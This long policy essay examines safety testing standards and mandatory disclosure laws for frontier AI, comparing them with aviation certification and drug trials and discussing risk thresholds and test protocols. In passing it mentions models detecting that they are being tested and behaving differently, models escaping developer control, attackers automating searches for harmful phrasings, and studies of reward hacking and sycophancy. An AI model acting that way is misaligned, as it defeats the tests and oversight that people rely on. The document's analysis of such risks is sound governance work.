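# Safety testing standards for AI systems and the mandatory disclosure of risks and failures

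## The parts of a safety testing and disclosure regime

A safety testing standard for AI is a written rule on how to find out whether an AI system is dangerous. A disclosure rule requires the company to tell a government or the public what it found and what later went wrong. Aircraft makers and drug companies have worked under both kinds of rules for decades. AI companies have come under them only recently, after some years of doing part of the testing and disclosure voluntarily. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California was the first US state to adopt such rules, in September 2025 (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *The new frontier*), and New York and Illinois followed.

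These laws are aimed mainly at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually define them by the amount of computation used in training. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the businesses that build products on it or the people who use those products.

### What a testing standard contains

A complete standard fixes what to test, how to test it, who does the testing and what result is acceptable. The US rule on evacuating large airliners covers all four. The manufacturer must show that a full load of passengers and crew can leave the aircraft within 90 seconds. The demonstration takes place in darkness or near-darkness, with no more than half of the emergency exits in use, and a minimum share of the participants must be over 50. The manufacturer runs the test, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to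 accept the result.

Nothing so definite exists for frontier models. Their developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An evaluator might give the model laboratory problems in virology, or test whether it can break into the servers on a copy of a company's network. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the most the model can do, because a half-hearted attempt will give a reassuring result whatever the model's real ability.

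Developers then compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users, or isolating it from the internet. A safety framework is the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. Some developers also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

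### Four separate duties

In public debate, people tend to conflate duties that serve different purposes, often by calling them all "transparency". A law can impose any of these duties without the others.

A duty to test requires the developer to learn about its system but not to share what it learns, so a company could test carefully and keep every result private.

A duty to allow outside checks requires a company to give outsiders access to its models or records. This is usually done through a third-party audit, in which an outside body uses non-public information to examine the developer's safety claims and practices. An audit can be narrow. The yearly audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers only whether a developer has followed its framework and met its publication duties, so a company with a dangerous model could pass.

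A duty to publish requires developers to make information public, mainly in a transparency report that is released with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Publication exposes a developer to criticism and comparison with its rivals, but readers cannot tell from the report alone whether the tests were any good.

A duty to report failures requires the developer to inform an authority of certain failures, called reportable incidents. Unlike published disclosures, these reports are often confidential. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a developer posts its transparency report on its own website but sends its report of a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that report is exempt from the Public Records Act. Aviation authorities also collect many reports of near misses, which are failures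 that could have caused serious harm but did not, though AI laws mostly do not require developers to report them.

All of these duties can apply before a model reaches customers. Developers use their own models for research and programming, often before release, and this internal deployment carries its own risks. California requires large developers to give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.

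### Aviation and medicine as complete systems

Regulators in both industries impose all four duties and also hold a power of approval. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites the two industries as fields where mandatory disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting keep information reliable when private incentives would not. The paper notes that AI evaluation has no comparable account of how such forces interact.

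In aviation, the FAA or its European counterpart must certify the design of a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer and the authority agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer shows compliance with each by calculation, ground test or flight test. The FAA allows approved employees of the manufacturer to make many of the findings on its behalf, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Once the type is in service, airlines and manufacturers must report specified occurrences, including many that harmed nobody, and pilots and controllers can report others through confidential voluntary schemes. A body separate from the regulator investigates accidents. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which determines the probable cause and issues recommendations but cannot change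 the rules itself. The FAA can then order every operator of the type to inspect or modify its aircraft.

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal studies and must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests the drug on people. Phase 1 trials examine dosage and side effects in a few dozen participants, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 may involve several thousand, and researchers usually assign them at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. FDA reviewers examine the data, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it for stated uses, with a label that lists the known risks. Monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale because trials are too small to reveal every risk. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including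 no cases. Companies must therefore pass on reports of harm from ordinary use to the FDA, which can require further studies, change the label or withdraw approval.

### How AI differs

Testers cannot list all the uses of a frontier model in advance, because the same model may tutor a child and operate a company's servers. The California Legislature included this breadth in its definition of a foundation model, the broader class to which frontier models belong. Under that definition, a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. An aircraft, by contrast, has a defined range of speeds, weights and altitudes, and a drug has an approved use. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large.

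Models also change after release. Developers retrain them, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough hardware can alter them. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for a significant design change. For AI models, California requires a new transparency report when a model is "substantially modified", but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough.

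Some people will try to make an AI model fail. Aviation and medicine also face deliberate harm, such as hijacking and poisoning, but certification tests and clinical trials mostly concern failures that nobody intends. If the participants in a drug trial resemble later patients, the rate of harm in the trial is a fair estimate of the rate afterwards. A similar estimate for an AI model would not cover attackers, who search for failures. If a model gives dangerous help in response to one phrasing in a million, that rate may be tolerable for ordinary users, but an attacker can find the phrasing by machine and share it with everyone else. The model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently from the way it behaves in use, making the test results unrepresentative.

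Developers write most of the tests for AI systems. Aircraft makers and drug companies also run their own tests, but they cannot set the pass mark alone. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) on carrying out California's law, observes that AI developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and that the state leaves them to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence. Having outsiders write the tests would not fully solve this problem, because developers can train towards any test they know. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and customers, and compared published benchmarks with benchmarks whose questions stay private. Keeping the questions private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The simulation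 is stylised and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to doubt that secrecy alone would make tests trustworthy.

Finally, there is no settled theory of how AI models fail. Engineers can calculate the greatest load a wing will meet in service, and the rules require the structure to bear one and a half times that load. Nobody can make the corresponding calculation for an AI model. Medicine often lacks a full theory too, but randomized trials make up for much of this by testing treatments on a sample of patients. Sampling is less reliable for AI models because their uses are open-ended and people deliberately attack them. The lack of both a settled theory and reliable sampling makes aviation-style certification so hard to copy. Failure reporting and outside access transfer more easily because they depend much less on knowing beforehand what will go wrong.

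This also helps to explain why legislators began with disclosure. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": an early rule may entrench a bad policy, and a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it grows weaker as evidence of danger accumulates and the rules stay the same.

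### The four main laws

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Operations" are the individual arithmetic steps of training, counted over the whole process.

| Law | Status | Whom it covers | Test | Let others check | Publish | Report failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Only as the developer's own framework provides | No, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Yes | Yes |
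| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | As in California | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; most provisions take effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California | Yes, by independent audit | Yes | Yes |
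| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | General-purpose duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties only for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Not under the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | In part, mostly as summaries | Yes |

Only the Californian and European duties bind developers today. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has been enacted but does not take effect until the new year. Its current text comes from the Senate's *S. 8828*, an amending bill that replaced the original article and aligned its definitions with California's. The Illinois law takes effect in two stages, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits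 of this kind. Earlier drafts of the Californian and New York laws required the use of outside evaluators, but both dropped the requirement before enactment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the think tank CSIS.

According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its AI Office began enforcement on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that three weeks later the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose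 models carry systemic risk. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Companies that decline, as Meta has, must show by other means that they meet the Act.

The American laws cover a narrow range of harm. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, a model that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of people one at a time would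 fall outside the definition, however many of them died. European law also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and damage to infrastructure or the environment.

The number of operations used to train a model is easy to count, which makes it a practical legal threshold, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the AI Office can bring a model below it under the rules or exempt one above it.

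No federal statute in the United States imposes any of the four duties on frontier developers. CSIS notes that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. An earlier order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Courts could still strike down the state laws, or Congress could preempt them.

Unlike aviation and drug regulation, none of the four laws makes release depend on an authority's approval. None sets a numerical standard like the 90-second limit in the evacuation rule. In the three states, the developer defines its own capability thresholds and must then comply with the framework that contains them. Under the European Code, the developer must at least justify to a regulator, the AI Office, its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026)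 states that nothing in California sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

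## Setting the level of risk a system must be shown to stay below

Someone must decide how much risk is tolerable before anyone can write a useful safety test. Aviation regulators did this with a scale that sets the permitted probability of a failure according to its severity. No AI law contains such a scale. One obstacle is that the rarer a failure has to be, the more testing it takes to show that it is rare, and the worst failures would require an impractical amount.

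### Aviation's scale

An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail, sorts these "failure conditions" by their effects, and shows that each is rare enough for its class. The FAA's current guidance on the method is *AC 25.1309-1B*, and European guidance uses the same classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
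| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 at most |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | About 1 in 10 million at most |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion at most |

The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing an overall accident target among individual failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. It then assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, which was a convenient guess, and gives each a hundredth of the total. Regulators based the overall objective on an accident record they were prepared to tolerate in new designs. When they devised the scale, airliners had about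 one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them.

In practice, the limit means that a catastrophic failure should never happen in the life of an aircraft type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

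Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. This protects passengers if the calculation is wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no failures in n trials, the largest plausible p is conventionally the one that gives this result a 5% chance, so the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n.

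Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% after 100 trials without a failure, and about 0.3% after 1,000. The same rule applies to hours of operation, so a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion per hour. A single aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to reach that total. A thousand aircraft would take 342 years, or longer if a failure occurred.

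When a hardware failure rate is too low to measure directly, engineers calculate it by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that a laboratory can measure, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method does not work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail together.

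In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center showed that classical statistical methods require an infeasible amount of testing to confirm the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, did not remove the need for this testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program did not remove it either, because that approach depends on the versions failing independently, and establishing independence at such low failure rates would take the same infeasible amount of testing.

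Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". In a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of a thousand more. For 99% confidence in the next thousand hours, the system must first run for 99,000 hours without failing.

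Cars raise the same difficulty, though the numbers are less extreme. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Deaths would occur, however, and estimating the true rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars matched the human crash rate, and the same fleet could drive that in a month.

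### Certifying the process instead

Aviation regulators responded to the software problem by examining how the manufacturer developed the software instead of relying on measured failure rates. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Software that could contribute to a catastrophe is at level A, and its developers must meet 71 objectives. At level D they must meet 26, and at level E none.

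The objectives concern the work and its records. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and trace the code back to the requirements, so that no requirement lacks code and no code lacks a requirement. They must test every requirement. At level A they must also show that the tests exercised every decision in the code, and that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. People who did not do the work must verify much of it. The standard does not equate level A with any failure rate. It relies on the professional judgement that careful work leaves few dangerous mistakes, which the record of airliner software broadly supports.

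The process depends on classifying hazards correctly at the start. Boeing's engineers rated unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight because they assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The software then behaved as its requirements specified, and pilots in two aircraft could not recover.

Some of this transfers to AI. A regulator could demand complete records, verification by people who did not build the system, and more rigour where the possible harm is worse. But tracing each part of the system to a requirement does not work for an AI model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. No engineer can match a given number to a requirement or find the numbers that serve none. Checking every decision in the code is equally unhelpful, since the program that runs a model is short and contains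 few of the decisions that matter. A developer can follow an exemplary process and still not know what it has built, so process standards for AI have to rely more on tests of the finished model.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove about an AI model

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and finds no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model handles 100 million requests a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The true number may be far lower, perhaps zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests. Lowering the bound to one dangerous answer a day would take 300 million tests without a dangerous answer.

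A tester can get a tighter bound by concentrating on requests where danger is possible. If one request in 10,000 concerns dangerous pathogens, the model receives 10,000 of these a day. If 10,000 tests drawn only from those requests produced no failures, the bound for that subject would fall to three failures a day. That bound would not cover cyberattacks, which need a separate sample.

All of these figures assume that the test prompts resemble real use. If the tests leave out 1% of real requests, perhaps because they are in a language the testers do not speak or come at the end of very long sessions, the model could fail on every one of those requests without failing a single test. The bound on the overall failure rate would then rise from 0.03% to about 1.03%, which at 100 million requests a day would allow more than a million failures a day. The 10,000 tests may also provide less evidence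 than 10,000 independent trials would. If they consist of 100 prompts, each reworded 100 times, they are much closer to 100 independent trials.

The assumption fails altogether when someone is attacking the system. If the true failure rate is at the bound of 3 in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 random attempts, as many as the testers did, has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same formula that produced the bound. Real attackers also learn from each attempt. In its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep strong protections against weapons misuse but declines to give "guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

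Safeguards can also lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, drew attention to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Tests run with a filter switched on are weak evidence of the risk during a period when part of it was missing.

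### The harm that the law names

California's definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) sets a severity threshold, which is half of what aviation's scale does. In setting it, legislators chose which harms a developer's framework may leave out. An attack that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would fall below the threshold, although a crash that killed 40 people would be in the worst class on the aviation scale. The definition also helps determine which failures a developer must report.

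The law sets no probability threshold for harm this severe. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition does not distinguish a chance of one in ten from one in a million. Two developers could read "material" quite differently and both believe they were complying. The law also has no classes of less severe harm with looser limits, so it gives little guidance on smaller harms that may be much more frequent.

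Companies may define "catastrophic" differently again. In its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it handles California's definition in separate compliance documents. The policy's threshold for novel biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. When a developer calls catastrophic risk "low", readers need to know whether a catastrophe starts at 50 deaths or at several million.

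### Capability thresholds and risk tiers

Most developers assess what a model can do instead of estimating probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a two-stage process. A developer first tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum says that judgement depends on how the developer will deploy the model and on "the broader risk landscape", and acknowledges that technical standards for the tests do not yet exist.

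Risk tiers are a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the European Code of Practice. One of its tiers covers models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The template tests for this by checking whether the model can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must secure its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. Every risk must also have at least one tier that the company's models have not yet reached, so that the company sets the rules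 for that tier before it has a model that reaches it.

The tier defines ability precisely but does not specify how much harm would follow. METR warned that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient for their tiers, and that it does not believe the template reduces risk to acceptable levels. Capability thresholds have this weakness in general. They set the point at which a developer should do more, but whether the added measures are enough depends on a level of tolerable risk that the framework may never specify.

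Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and its revisions show how hard it is to keep thresholds firm. The early versions defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it could not put these in place before reaching the next level. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It also dropped its requirement for a sixfold margin between a tested model and a threshold, because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure.

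Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic divided the policy into plans it would carry out whatever its competitors did and recommendations for the industry that it would not promise to follow alone. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the world may end up less safe, because the least careful companies will set the pace. The plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation. Anthropic also withdrew the implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risk acceptable, and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months.

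Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, objected that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments and use Anthropic as an excuse. Their overall view was still fairly favourable. They pointed out that the old promise had always contained an escape clause, and that crossing a threshold had such serious consequences for Anthropic that it had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. They thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep.

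Others had believed the promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Williams and Freund are probably right that a pledge with an undisclosed way out is worse than an open refusal. But their argument also shows how little a self-imposed limit can achieve when the company that sets it also bears the consequences of crossing it.

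Anthropic's threshold for automated research reflects its concern that AI could speed up AI development so much that every other danger arrives quickly. Under version 3.4, one way to cross the threshold is to make two years of progress in one, compared with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, for reasons that plausibly involve automation. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by nine, a year at double the pace would multiply them by about 81. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July to exclude cases where AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

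In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted evidence and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

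On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that twenty days later the company paused the general release of new advanced models. The policy's plans for the threshold do not require such a pause, though the company kept the right to make one.

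In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) predicts that every frontier developer will treat its risk thresholds flexibly. He expects a company to move a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though the threshold had been crossed if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. The second response is reassuring, but both make safety depend on the company's judgement at the time. A threshold is useful to outsiders only if the company must follow it even when it disagrees.

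### Should the limit be a number?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". People who favour numerical targets want to know how small. Without a number, a regulator cannot tell whether a safeguard is worth its cost, compare two developers, or notice when ten small risks add up to a large one.

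Describing risk in words can also hide disagreement. After colleagues of the CIA analyst Sherman Kent jointly wrote of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951, he asked them what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. AI developers rely on similar phrases. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its overall judgement on claims that various dangers are "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". An agreed number would have made it easier to see how much Anthropic and METR disagreed.

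The main objection to setting a risk threshold is the lack of data. Aviation regulators started from an accident record, but there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, noted that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm and that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

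One reply is to build the estimate from parts, as nuclear engineers do. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack, that unrestricted help from a model would raise each group's chance of success by two percentage points, and that safeguards fail to stop one such group in 100. The model then adds 10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years. With the estimate laid out this way, others can dispute each assumption, and the developer can see that the safeguards are a part it can improve and test.

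It also shows how uncertain the answer is. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be anywhere from one attack in 500,000 years to two every year. The nuclear precedent also gives some reason for caution. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers soon found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. Between 1979 and 2011, five commercial power reactors suffered meltdowns in roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, several times the estimated rate, although the study had covered only American designs. Engineers still use the method, largely because it shows which parts of a plant add most to the danger.

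Putting a number on a risk can also make wishful thinking look authoritative. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' rough estimate was much more useful than describing the risk in words, but the managers' estimate was worse than having no number at all. It matters a great deal who makes the estimate and what they stand to gain from it.

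A standard can set a numerical limit without an absolute base rate by limiting the increase in risk over a comparison group, as medicine has done. From 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval, and a 30% increase afterwards, using the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The agency withdrew this guidance in 2020, after large trials had provided reassurance. An AI developer can similarly compare people who attempt a dangerous task with and without the model. The comparison must have a fixed starting point, because if every new model may add 20% to the risk left by its predecessor, ten models can multiply the original risk by more than six. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

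Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Developers would use numerical limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. This seems the best use of numbers at present. Risk estimates are too uncertain to determine whether a system passes, but using them to set thresholds requires developers to state the level of risk they accept.

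### What the standard should put in writing

An entry for biological weapons could begin by defining the harm as an attack that kills more than 50 people and would have failed without the model's help, judged against the tools available on a fixed date. The regulator would then set a tolerated level of risk for the whole industry and divide it up, as aviation regulators did. If society would accept one additional attack in 1,000 years, and ten developers each had five routes to an attack, such as stolen weights or a tricked safeguard, each route would be allowed one attack in 50,000 years. These figures are illustrative. Choosing the real ones is a political decision about who bears how much risk for whose benefit, and developers currently make it by default.

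No test could demonstrate a rate as low as one catastrophe in 50,000 years, so the standard must specify what other evidence will count. For common and milder failures, it can require random samples of real use and a stated upper bound on the failure rate. For deliberate attacks, it should specify how much skilled effort the safeguards must withstand. For catastrophe, it should require a written estimate with its range and inputs, and a second estimate from someone with no stake in the model. The standard should also include aviation's ban on single points of failure, which helps even when the estimates are wrong. If the standard had required a second, independent barrier behind Anthropic's classifiers, an unnoticed gap in them would have mattered less.

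The standard must also specify who decides whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's own assessment, with approval from the board and a separate trust if the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Anthropic wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to judge such arguments across the industry. Those third parties should also approve any change to a threshold, and the old threshold should remain in force until they do.

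Finally, someone has to bear the burden of proof when the evidence is uncertain. In aviation it is the manufacturer, which does not get a certificate for its aircraft unless it can show that a failure is rare enough. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer with a measured acceleration of 1.97 and a limit of 2 would have to act as though it had crossed the limit, unless it could show that its measurement error was smaller than the gap.

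## Writing a test protocol that can reveal danger

Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers write a protocol that says which patients they will admit, which outcome they will judge the treatment by, how many patients they need and when they may stop early. They fix all this in advance because anyone who has already seen the data can usually find a flattering way to read it. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing the same outcome repeatedly also produces false positives. If researchers test for significance at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as they find it, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

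Researchers can easily rewrite a private protocol, so a 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where they declare their primary and secondary outcomes. Leading medical journals later refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered beforehand.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 later trials. Researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

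Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in nearly half of these trials. Researchers in the earlier period often had that freedom, since seven of the 30 earlier papers never said which outcome was primary.

Kaplan and Irvin say their comparison cannot show that registration caused the change. They found little support for some other explanations. For example, trials used placebos about as often in both periods, so the later drugs were not being tested against other drugs more often. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall, but we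 can't tell how much from 55 trials.

### Why AI tests need an extra protection

An AI safety test protocol has to set a minimum size and effort for the test, as well as stop the tester from picking among the results. Developers usually hope a safety test will find nothing, and running too few tests or skimping on elicitation gives them that result. Drug companies have the opposite incentive over sample size, because a trial with too few patients will probably fail to show that their drug works.

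Medicine once had the same problem with side effects. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recounts that early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, led to the modern requirement that trials be large enough and planned in advance.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but it is feasible. Gringras preregistered a study with 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, and Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reported 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The reporting checklist *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a public, timestamped plan before anyone builds the evaluation.

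Registration exposes mistakes, though it does not prevent them. After registering, Gringras discovered that one set of questions, meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not test a safety property at all. Gringras registered an addendum with new questions and kept the old ones as a comparison, so readers can see what changed and why.

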